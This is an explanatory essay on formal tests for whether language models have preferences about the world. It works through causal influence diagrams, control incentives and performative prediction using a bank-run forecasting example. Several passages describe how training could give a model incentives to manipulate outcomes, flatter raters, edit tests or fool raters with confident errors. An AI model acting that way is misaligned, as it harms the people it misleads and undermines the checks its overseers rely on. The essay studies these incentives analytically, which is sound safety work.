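# Formal criteria for a model lacking world-directed preferences

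## The claim to be judged, and a worked case to judge it on

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that a capable system with a goal out in the world has reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and mislead its operators, because those steps help with almost any goal. Some AI safety researchers argue that a model trained only to predict text has no preferences about the world beyond its own output, and so has no motive to interfere with anything.

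This hope is older than today's chatbots. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, connect it to earlier proposals for an "oracle AI", a system that makes forecasts and does not pursue goals on its own. They also point out a difficulty with forecasts, which can change the thing they predict. An oracle that publishes stock price forecasts, for example, may move the market. Whether the oracle then has anything like a preference about the market depends on what counts as a preference. Researchers have proposed several formal criteria that bear on this question, which give different answers for text predictors.

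### Three stages at which to judge a model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Given half a recipe or half a quarrel, it continues the text. The same network can pass through three stages, and a claim about its preferences may hold at one stage but not another.

During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text. At each position, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token a little more probable. The model's outputs cannot change the text.

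Then people use the model with its weights frozen. A program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. The outputs now reach readers who may act on them, but no score comes back to the model.

In post-training, developers change the weights again, often by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The model produces whole answers, people or automatic graders rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The score now depends on the model's own output, and can also depend on that output's effects.

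### What porby means by "goal agnostic"

porby, a pseudonymous author who posts on the AI safety forum LessWrong, gives a detailed statement of the claim. porby's 2023 *FAQ* defines a goal-agnostic system by two conditions. They need names because a system can meet one without the other.

The rarity condition requires that a randomly picked stretch of the system's behaviour have only a negligible chance of amounting to a dangerously capable optimiser. Such an optimiser has preferences about the outside world and resists correction. By "negligible" porby means far less than one in a thousand, comparable to the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that gives no practical clue to the original. A story about somebody planning lunch easily meets the condition. A description of a genius bent on destroying the world would also meet it, but a simulation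 of that genius would not.

The description condition requires that the system as a whole have no unconditional preferences about external states of the world, and that it be best described as an agent whose utility function rewards only the mapping from input to output.

porby shows why the description condition is too weak alone with a deliberately bad machine. InertBot does nothing. DevilBot outputs whatever leads to the worst results. Wire both to a switch and the combined machine has no unconditional preferences, since everything depends on the switch, yet half of its settings are catastrophic. A large language model resembles a switch with vastly more positions (porby writes 10^500, as an illustration and not a measurement), of which hardly any correspond to a DevilBot.

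The claim depends heavily on the word "unconditional". In the discussion beneath the *FAQ*, porby answers a question about thermostats by saying that a thermostat is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way, but one already set to 72 degrees is not. A language model's prompt works like the dial. It can lead the model to write the lines of a character who plays chess to win. porby accepts that such a character has preferences about the board, but the claim is about the underlying model that produces the character.

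The *FAQ* argues that we should expect training to produce such machinery, starting with a predictor that imitates a single chess player. One utility function might fit both the player and the predictor, and it might well include preferences about the board. The predictor must then also imitate a player of antichess, a variant in which each side tries to lose its pieces. If it applies the antichess preferences to an ordinary game, its predictions get worse and training corrects this, so each set of preferences ends up tied to its own context. As the training data grows to include Go, every other game, all levels of skill, and then novels, data logs and computer programs, the preferences shared across all of it shrink to nothing. The argument depends on this breadth, and porby accepts that a predictor of one particular human in all circumstances would not be goal agnostic, because humans are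 not.

This is an argument about what training ought to favour, without experimental support. porby lists whether current systems are goal agnostic among the open questions. Small experiments could not prove the claim for future models, porby writes, though evidence against it "would be a huge update". porby is more cautious about post-training. Fine-tuning a model into a helpful assistant may build in values that no longer depend on the prompt, though porby suspects this departure from goal agnosticism is slight in chatbots at the 2023 level. Heavy reinforcement learning on a rare and distant reward worries porby more, because such a reward does not determine which goals the system acquires along the way. Even a system that meets both conditions is not safe with every user, because neither condition limits how easily someone could deliberately steer it towards something terrible.

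### Any behaviour maximises some utility

The description condition relies on a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over gambles can be described this way exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third gamble leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. The 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* states that an individual agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms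 cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

This test places almost no constraint on behaviour. Let π be any system's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it outputs. Define a utility function that equals 1 for every history in which the output always matches π, and 0 for every other history. The system then gets the highest possible utility by doing what it was going to do anyway. The same construction covers a language model that draws its words at random, provided the whole list of probabilities is treated as the output. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to doing, in each situation, whatever it in fact does.

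The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to argue that a rational machine need not be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, reduces his case to two premises. All behaviour maximises some utility, and some behaviour is not directed at a goal, so maximising a utility does not make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument as sound and objects only that it leaves out a real connection between coherence and goals. Since a chess engine, a stone and a base model all maximise some utility, a test for world-directed preferences can distinguish between them only if it restricts what the utility may be about.

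porby sees the problem and reverses the burden. The fact that one can write down a utility over inputs and outputs for some system proves nothing, since one could do the same for a person. What matters is whether a description in terms of unconditional preferences about the world fails. Here the definition is looser than it looks. If the words on a screen are part of the world, and so is the prompt above them, then the same trick turns any mapping from prompts to words into a preference about states of the screen, and the description never quite fails. The usable version of the condition is in a footnote, where "best described" means that the input-output utility is among the simplest descriptions of the system. That is a reasonable standard, but the *FAQ* supplies no way to measure simplicity, so two people could apply it to one model and disagree.

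### Causal graphs and honest scores

More exact criteria restrict the utility according to what the system's output can cause. They use causal graphs, in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged, which differs from observing the variable. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, because no arrow runs from barometer to weather. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with some nodes marked as decisions and others as utilities.

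A base model's policy is the function, fixed by its weights, that maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token. One can intervene on a single output, for instance by overwriting one word, or on the policy, by replacing the function.

Training also needs a way to score probabilities. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually assigns, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues give two relevant examples, the logarithmic score and the quadratic score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and its negative is the loss that developers use to train large language models. The quadratic score is equivalent to a penalty on squared error.

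Properness is easy to check for squared error with two outcomes. Let an event happen with probability r, and let the forecast be q. The expected penalty is r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², which rearranges to

(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (q − r)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q = r. The term r(1 − r) is the randomness of the event, which the forecaster cannot change.

It can do nothing, at least as long as r stays fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly makes this assumption, that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and notes that most later work on scoring rules also makes it. The 2025 paper relates the assumption to the structure of a causal graph, in which, roughly, no open path may lead from the forecast to the event.

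### A forecast that can cause a bank run

A run on a bank breaks that assumption in an obvious way, since depositors who hear that others may withdraw their money have reason to withdraw their own. Suppose a model outputs a probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run, and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. If nobody sees the forecast, runs occur at a rate of 0.3. If a newspaper prints it, the rate becomes

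r(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Publishing the forecast adds an arrow from forecast to run in the causal graph. Setting a published forecast to 0 lowers the rate to 0.1 and setting it to 1 raises the rate to 0.9, whereas changing an unpublished forecast has no effect on the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues also use a bank run as an example, but with a curved response under which three different forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, would each come true if published. The straight-line response used here keeps the arithmetic short and has only one such forecast.

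Putting r(q) into the expected penalty and simplifying gives the loss of any published forecast:

L(q) = 0.1 + 0.6q(1 − q).

How a model behaves in this situation depends on how its developers trained it.

*The static forecaster* learned from records made before anyone published forecasts. Its best answer on those records was 0.3, and because its weights are frozen, it still outputs 0.3 after the newspaper starts printing forecasts. The rate moves to 0.34, so the forecast is slightly too low.

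*The retrained forecaster* begins the same way, but its developers collect the new outcomes and train it on them. It outputs 0.34, which pushes the rate to 0.372. After the next round it outputs 0.372, and the rate rises to 0.3976. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.479. The process stops at 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. That forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is accurate once its own effect is included. It is the only fixed point because the response has a slope of 0.8, and any slope below 1 damps the forecast's influence.

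*The steering forecaster* comes from a different procedure, which publishes various forecasts and keeps whichever had the lowest loss. Since q(1 − q) peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, q = 0 and q = 1 tie exactly for the lowest loss. A procedure that starts at 0.3 and reduces the loss in small steps will move toward 0, the opposite direction to the retrained forecaster.

| Forecaster | Published forecast | Resulting run rate | Error term | Randomness term | Expected loss |
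|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.0016 | 0.2244 | 0.226 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steering | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Steering | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The accurate forecast has the highest possible loss in this case. Each round of retraining makes the forecast more accurate but increases its loss, because it moves the run rate closer to 0.5. The steering forecaster accepts an error of ten percentage points to make the bank more predictable. It doesn't favour the bank's survival or its failure, since it does equally well with a run rate of 0.1 or 0.9. The formal criteria differ on whether a pull towards predictability counts as a preference about the world.

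The same thing happens under the logarithmic loss of language models. A forecast of 0 or 1 risks an infinite loss, but the best published forecast is still close to one of them, at about 0.04 or 0.96. Its expected loss is 0.46, against 0.69 at the fixed point. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues construct, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a damped response whose only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the response varies, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. But they show that repeated retraining leads to fixed points or close to them. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does discourage it, in a model that also includes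 audits.

porby concedes part of this. Asked about predictions that influence their own outcome, porby agrees that such a prediction could in principle vary freely, then answers that a prompt nearly always contains enough information to narrow it down. A model would need a consistent bias towards harmful self-fulfilling forecasts before they became its habit. That is plausible for a base model, whose pretraining resembles that of the static forecaster. It is less reassuring once outcomes feed back into training. Successive models that learn from text written after their predecessors' release are in something like the position of the retrained forecaster, and post-training that scores an output by its results could, if the results include the effect on readers, produce the steering one.

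One cannot tell from the output alone which of these a given model is. A static forecaster whose records covered only years without a run would also output 0, for a reason unrelated to how depositors react. To tell it from the steering forecaster, one has to know how the forecast was produced, or what it would have been if depositors had ignored the newspaper.

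## Reading incentives off a causal diagram

Telling the static forecaster from the steering one requires knowing what each forecast could affect and what the developers scored. A causal influence diagram records both. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for working out from the diagram which variables a system would do better by observing, responding to or controlling. People originally drew these diagrams to help themselves make decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do when trained on a given objective.

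### Drawing the diagram

The graph has three types of node. A decision node is a choice the system makes. A utility node is a number that the system's training maximizes, and no arrows leave it. Every other variable is a chance node. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the system sees that variable before it chooses.

In the bank-run case, the decision is the forecast and the utility is the score, which is minus the squared error. Whether depositors run is a chance node. Suppose the bank's reserves are another. Low reserves make a run more likely, and they also show up in a quarterly report that the forecaster reads. The forecaster also reads a note that an analyst wrote from the report alone. The arrows are:

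- reserves → report → note
- reserves → run → score
- report → forecast, and note → forecast
- forecast → score

Printing the forecast in a newspaper adds one more arrow, forecast → run.

The graph specifies only which variables directly affect which. A model of the graph adds a function that sets each variable except the decision from the variables pointing at it and some random noise, with probabilities for the noise. A policy supplies the function for the decision, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total utility. Many models share the same graph, and the tests below use only the graph.

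### What the forecaster would gain by knowing, and what it responds to

A variable has *value of information* if the system can reach a strictly higher expected utility by seeing the variable before it chooses. Suppose nobody prints the forecast. Half of all banks have low reserves and a run rate of 0.5, and the other half have a run rate of 0.1, so the average is 0.3 as before. A forecaster that knows nothing about the bank does best by outputting 0.3, with an expected penalty of 0.21. One that reads an accurate report outputs 0.5 or 0.1, with an expected penalty of 0.17. The report has value of information because seeing it lowers the expected penalty by 0.04.

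The graphical test starts by drawing an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. The next step is to check whether information can travel from the variable to a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the system observes. The rules for this are called d-separation. Information passes along a chain (A → B → C) or out from a common cause (A ← B → C) unless B is known. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), information passes only if B, or something downstream of B, is known.

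The report passes this test because a path runs from it back to the reserves, then forward to the run and on to the score, and the forecaster observes none of the variables in between. The analyst's note fails because the report and the forecast block every path from it to the score. The test does not apply to variables downstream of the decision, since an arrow from one of them back to the decision would create a loop.

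A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable from outside, with the policy held fixed, would change the decision in at least some circumstances. The test uses a graph that Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction, which leaves out the arrows into the decision from observations that failed the previous test. Here, only the note's arrow is removed. A variable passes if a directed path leads from it to the decision in this graph. The reserves and the report pass, but the note does not.

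A graph can admit a response incentive on a variable that has no value of information. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university's model predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and affects grades only through the school. Given the school, an applicant's race would not help predict grades, so race has no value of information. But a change of race could change the school, and through it the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race.

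### What it would gain by controlling

A variable has *value of control* if the system could do better by choosing the rule that sets it. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to a utility. The run passes this test whether or not the forecast is published. For example, if a forecaster with no report and an unpublished forecast could also dictate what depositors do, it would prevent a run, forecast 0 and cut its expected penalty from 0.21 to zero.

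This tells us little about the forecaster, which has no such power. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection to earlier work on incentives. By the standard in that earlier work, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

An *instrumental control incentive* adds the condition that the system can affect the variable through its own decision. Let U be the total utility, X the variable and d some alternative decision. Write X_d for the value that X would have taken under d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X takes that value but everything else follows from the decision the system actually made. In Carey and colleagues' version of the definition, there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation with non-zero probability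 and some alternative d satisfy

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages assume that policy and that situation.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by giving the system two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, there is a control incentive on X.

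In the worked case, ignoring the reserves, the run rate after the newspaper prints a forecast q is r(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, each with an expected penalty of 0.1. If the actual forecast is still scored but depositors react as though the newspaper had printed 0.5, the run rate becomes 0.5. The expected penalty then rises to 0.5 for either optimal forecast, so there is a control incentive on the run. If nobody prints the forecast, depositors behave the same way whichever alternative forecast is substituted, and the penalty does not change.

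The definition depends only on whether the two averages differ, not on which value of X the system would choose. The steering forecaster does equally well with a run rate of 0.1 or 0.9, but it still has a control incentive on the run. An incentive to make X more predictable is therefore enough to meet the criterion.

### Why a path is the test

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility.

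If there is no such path, then either no path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility. In the first case, X would have had the same value under any alternative decision. In the second, changing X does not affect the utility. Either way U_{X_d} equals U, so no model with this graph contains the incentive. This half of the argument shows that the test is *sound*.

If there is a path, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is fixed at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision stays at 1 but X takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility falls to 0. The averages differ, so at least one model with this graph contains the incentive, which makes the test *complete*.

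The test can therefore rule out an incentive, but otherwise it shows only that one is possible. Everitt and colleagues also prove soundness and completeness for the other three tests, which have the same limitation. For example, the graph admits value of information for the bank's reserves because the report might be inaccurate. But if the report states the reserves exactly, the forecaster gains nothing by checking the vault.

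### Verdicts on the bank run

The table shows which incentives each graph admits.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Report | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Analyst's note | no | no | no | no |
| Run, forecast unpublished | yes | no | yes | no |
| Run, forecast published and scored | does not apply | no | yes | yes |

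The static forecaster has no control incentive on the run in training or in use, because neither stage has the full path forecast → run → score. Its training records predate any published forecast, and it receives no score in use. The steering forecaster has the full path.

The retrained forecaster is harder to classify, because its classification depends on how many rounds of training the diagram includes. In each round, its developers score candidate forecasts against runs that happened while the previous forecast was in print. A candidate cannot change those runs, so a diagram of one round contains no path. If two rounds are drawn as one decision, with their penalties added together, the first forecast affects the run used to score the second, which creates a path. Anyone minimising the total penalty would open with a forecast of 0. The first-round penalty would be 0.30, but the run rate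 would fall to 0.1, so an accurate second forecast would add only 0.09, for a total of 0.39. Starting with the honest forecast of 0.3 gives a total of about 0.43. The retrained forecaster still starts with 0.3, so the one-round diagram fits its behaviour. This is because its training treats each round's data as fixed.

*MONA* (2025) uses the same theorem to compare two ways of training an agent on a task with many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. If training instead scores each step separately, by an immediate reward and an approval signal, the agent has a control incentive only on the state and rewards of the current step.

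Developers can also remove the path on purpose. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) studies a question-answering system whose published answers can come true because people believe them, such as a forecast that a company will go bankrupt. The paper analyses Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle. After each question, a coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the system's reward is 0 whatever happens. If nobody reads it, the reward depends on whether the answer was right. Each case removes one link of the path, so the system cannot increase its reward by influencing the world.

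In the bank example, this scheme scores the forecaster only against the unpublished rate, so its best answer is 0.3. The scheme has the same small error as the static forecaster, but it removes the reason to steer.

### What the tests leave open

The graphical criteria give only a yes or no answer and don't measure how strong an incentive is. If printing a forecast moved the run rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, the graph would be the same as in the worked case. A model can also contain an arrow that makes no difference to the optimal policy's utility. Everitt and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper that almost all choices of probabilities would produce an incentive wherever the graph permits one, by analogy with a known result about d-separation, but they do not prove it.

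The tests also describe optimal policies, but training may produce a network that is far from optimal. The 2019 paper acknowledges that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, and defends it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. This is a reasonable argument for taking a "yes" seriously in the long run, but it doesn't show that a given network steers, or that it represents depositors at all.

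The absence of an instrumental control incentive does not rule out side effects, meaning changes that an optimal policy causes without gaining anything from them. The static forecaster's small effect on the run rate is an example. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies AI systems that can change what people want, adopts a broader definition of an incentive to influence, partly because the narrower one treats such effects as accidents. The narrower definition seems right for identifying preferences, since a forecaster that moves the bank by accident has no preference about it. But the distinction may not matter for safety, because the bank's depositors could be harmed either way.

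A causal diagram cannot show a system's reasons for choosing its policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by those reasons, whereas control incentives concern what optimal policies would gain or lose through a variable. Both definitions give the same graphical test, so passing it cannot show which definition a system meets.

The tests cover only one decision by one decision-maker. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) lists this as a limitation of existing work on incentives. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the value-of-information test to a class of diagrams with several decisions, but leaves control incentives to future work.

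The single-decision test can miss an incentive when a second component is also learning. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic learns to predict their reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads from its action through the state of the world to that score. Yet the actor behaves as though it were trying to control the state, because the critic's scores track the rewards that follow. The same could happen at the bank. Suppose a critic learns from experience what penalty each printed forecast receives, and the forecaster is trained to produce forecasts that the critic scores highly. The forecaster would move to 0 or 1 even though no path to its utility passes through the run. Everitt, Fox and colleagues therefore restrict the test to cases where nothing else adapts to the change under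 consideration.

Finally, the tests are reliable only if the graph is correct. They assume that a system reasons causally, so they would not cover a forecaster that treated its own output as evidence about what similar forecasters elsewhere will print. Even for causal reasoners, someone has to know which arrows exist. Everitt and colleagues point out that many arrows follow from design choices, such as what the developers score, though their redesign of a content recommender removes the incentive to manipulate users only if its click predictor ignores changes in users' opinions. Other arrows depend on people the developers do not control. If an employee leaks unpublished forecasts to depositors, and the developers score the model on what the depositors then do, there is a path from forecast to bank run to score that the graph omits.

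## Drawing the diagram of a language model in training and in use

Leaving out a single arrow, such as the leak from forecaster to depositors, can reverse the conclusion. With a language model, the arrows also change from one stage to the next, so the same network needs several diagrams. In each, the decision is the model's output, and the question is whether a directed path leads from that output, through some part of the world, to a score.

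### Pretraining on a fixed corpus

Suppose the training text contains an old newspaper article about a bank, and the model must assign probabilities to the word after "On Monday the depositors". The relevant arrows are:

- depositors' behaviour → earlier words of the article → model's output
- depositors' behaviour → next word → score
- model's output → score

The model receives the logarithmic score for the word the journalist wrote. The only arrow leaving the output goes to the score, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the depositors, the article or anything else. It still admits value of information and value of control on the depositors' behaviour, as does the graph for an unpublished forecast.

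Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw supervised learning the same way, because the process that produces the training labels does not depend on the system's answers. The structure also holds along the length of a document. The training program shows the model the journalist's actual words at every position, so an odd output at one position leaves the rest of the article unchanged. (The computation behind one output can still help with later tokens, which matters for tests of myopia but adds no path through the world.)

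Everything that determines the text lies upstream: the events, the people who write about them, the web pages, and the software that collects and filters those pages. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this chain to a camera pointed at the world, whose pictures the model learns to predict. A good predictor has to represent the camera as well as the world, since both affect the next token. So the diagram can contain many arrows from the world to the score and still have none from the output to the world.

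The graphical test is sound, so its conclusion holds as long as the corpus stays fixed. If a developer lets a partly trained model write or select the documents it will train on next, the diagram needs an arrow from the model's output to the corpus.

### Use with frozen weights

Once people use the model, its outputs affect the world. For example, someone might read an answer, move their savings and come back with another question. But nothing scores these outputs, so the diagram has no utility node that a path could lead to.

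Taken literally, the test then finds no control incentive on any variable. This result is uninformative because, without a utility, all policies are equally optimal, so every frozen system would pass, even porby's DevilBot. It is more accurate to say that the test does not apply.

One way around this is to carry the score over from training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the utility of a frozen system "a kind of fiction", but they keep it because the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, which helps to predict its behaviour. The static forecaster matches their conclusion that a system trained on independent labels will keep answering as though its answers had no effect on the outcome, even when they do.

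But the training records alone don't establish this, because records made before anyone published a forecast fit two rules equally well. A model could report the rate found in similar past cases, or it could report whichever number will receive the lowest penalty. The rules agree until somebody reads the forecast. After that, the first gives the static forecaster's answer and the second gives the steering forecaster's. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists this kind of generalisation among four ways a model could come to exploit its influence without any training step rewarding it for doing so. Hubinger and colleagues likewise include "an agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss" among the things a pretrained model might turn out to be. They think a plain predictor is more likely than this comparison suggests, because prediction is a simple objective. The diagram can neither support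 nor undermine that argument, which is about what training tends to produce.

A language model in use is in an extreme version of the same situation at every token, because the program draws the next word from the model's own forecast. If the model gives one of two candidate words probability q, that word appears at a rate of exactly q, so every forecast is accurate. A squared-error score carried over from training would give an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0 or 1. A model that minimized this penalty would write the most predictable text possible, such as one word repeated forever. Whether the carried-over diagram contains a path depends on whether "the training score" in use means this score or a comparison with what a human would have written. The distinction did not matter in training, where the text was fixed.

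### Post-training by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning puts the output upstream of the score. A simple diagram for a chatbot that can also run programs has these arrows:

- prompt → answer → rater's impression → reward
- prompt → answer → program run → files and test results → reward

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the rater's impression, the files and the test results, since each lies on a path from answer to reward. The system may gain by changing them as its developers want, by writing a clear explanation or a correct program, but it may also gain by flattering the rater or editing the tests. The diagram is the same in both cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raised this concern about training on human approval. A system trained that way without constraints likely has an incentive to obtain approval by any available means, and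 authoritative wording can lead raters to approve wrong answers.

In practice, people seldom rate every answer. Developers commonly collect ratings, train a second network called a reward model to predict them, and use that network to score the answers. If the developers freeze the reward model before reinforcement learning starts, no path leads from a new answer through a person to its reward, because the raters have already finished their work. But the reward model still plays the role of the critic in the actor-critic example. If confident mistakes fooled the raters, the reward model has learned to give such mistakes high scores, and the chatbot learns to write them, behaving as though it were trying to fool a rater.

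The path through people reappears if developers collect new ratings during training. In Everitt, Kumar and colleagues' diagram of this method, the reward at each step depends on a reward model trained on all the feedback so far, which people gave after seeing the system's earlier behaviour. An early answer can therefore affect how the reward model scores later ones.

How much of the world lies on the path depends partly on the length of an episode, the stretch of activity that one total reward covers. *MONA* showed that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state. An agent that runs programs for 200 steps before anyone scores it therefore has, at step 50, a control incentive on all the remaining states. Even within one chat answer, an early word affects the words after it and the rating they share. In pretraining, by contrast, each position has its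 own score, and the next word is already fixed.

### Successive models

Later models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of work on this subject, distinguishes several kinds of feedback loop, two of which apply here. In a model feedback loop, training data depends on decisions that people based on the model's earlier predictions. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision changes events, and the changed events go back into training. If a chatbot tells enough people that a bank is shaky, they may withdraw their money, newspapers will report the run, and the next corpus will contain the reports. The chatbot's text can also enter the corpus more directly, when people post its sentences online.

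A diagram of one generation gives the same result as for any pretraining, because the corpus is fixed before the new model trains and the model's outputs cannot change it. If the diagram covers two generations and counts both losses, a path runs from the older model's output through the web to the newer model's loss, and the graph admits a control incentive on whatever people read and write in between. The two-generation diagram describes the system only if something selects the older model's weights by the newer model's loss, which ordinary training does not do. Explaining what ordinary training does instead requires the theory of performative prediction, in which publishing a forecast changes the outcome.

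### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with weights θ. The *performative risk* of θ is the model's expected loss on D(θ). They define two kinds of solution.

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data that it brings about. Retraining on that data returns the same model.

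A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is tested on the data it would bring about.

The bank run shows the difference. Let p be the forecast that depositors read and f the forecast that receives the penalty. As before, the run rate is r(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so the expected penalty is

R(p, f) = (f − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

A forecast is stable if, with p held fixed, f = p gives the lowest penalty. A forecast of 0.5 is stable because the run rate at p = 0.5 is also 0.5. A forecast of 0 is not, because R(0, 0) is 0.1 and a forecast of 0.1 scored on the same depositors would have a penalty of 0.09. A forecast is optimal if it minimizes R(p, p), where p and f change together, and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. If developers retrain the steering forecaster on its own results, its forecast moves from 0 to 0.1, and its penalty rises to 0.154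 once the newspaper prints the new number.

This corresponds closely to the control-incentive test. Minimising over f with p fixed removes the arrow from forecast to run, while minimising over both leaves it in place. A procedure that treats its data as given should therefore produce stable forecasts, and one that accounts for its own influence should produce optimal ones.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the difference has a simple formula. A coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where ½ + θ is the published forecast and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. (Their version also has a mirror-image coin biased towards tails.) Under squared error, a forecaster that ignores its influence sets θ = μ, while the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the three forecasts are 0.70, 0.75 and about 0.83.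 The coin then comes up heads at rates of 0.74, 0.75 and about 0.77, and the expected penalties are 0.194, 0.1875 and 0.183. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads because pushing the coin further from even odds lowers the expected penalty by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

Retraining lowers the penalty in this case but raised it for the bank, because the influence is stronger in the bank's case. Measured from ½, the bank has μ = 0 and ε = 0.8. When ε is greater than ½, 1 − 2ε is negative and the penalty curve opens downward, so the best forecasts are at the ends of the range and the stable forecast, 0.5, is the worst.

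Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the strength of the influence, ε, is less than γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum and β how fast its gradient can change. For squared error both are 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which the bank meets. Without such a condition there may be no stable forecast. Suppose a central bank rescues the bank whenever the published forecast of a run is ½ or more, and otherwise lets it fail. A forecast of 1 then prevents the run and a forecast of 0 lets it happen, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

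Researchers disagree about how much the gap between the solutions matters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. This bound is reassuring if influence is weak, but for the bank it allows a gap of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it rules out little. The actual gap is 0.5. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimising the performative risk directly. These methods help a decision-maker who bears the loss, but they don't suit someone who wants a forecaster without a stake in its subject, because they are designed to produce the steering forecaster.

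The same formulas apply to text. Suppose that where either spelling would do, 40 per cent of people write "grey" and the rest write "gray", and that a fifth of the next corpus is the current model's unedited output. If the model writes "grey" with probability q, the rate in the next corpus is 0.32 + 0.2q. Repeated retraining settles at 0.4, the human rate, wherever the model starts. The value of q that minimises loss on the next corpus is about 0.37, because favouring the more common spelling makes that corpus slightly easier to predict, but the gain in squared error is under 0.001. If half or more of the corpus came from the model, the optimal policy would be never to write "grey", while retraining would still settle at 0.4, though more slowly. The pull towards uniformity comes entirely from choosing the current model by its loss on the next corpus.

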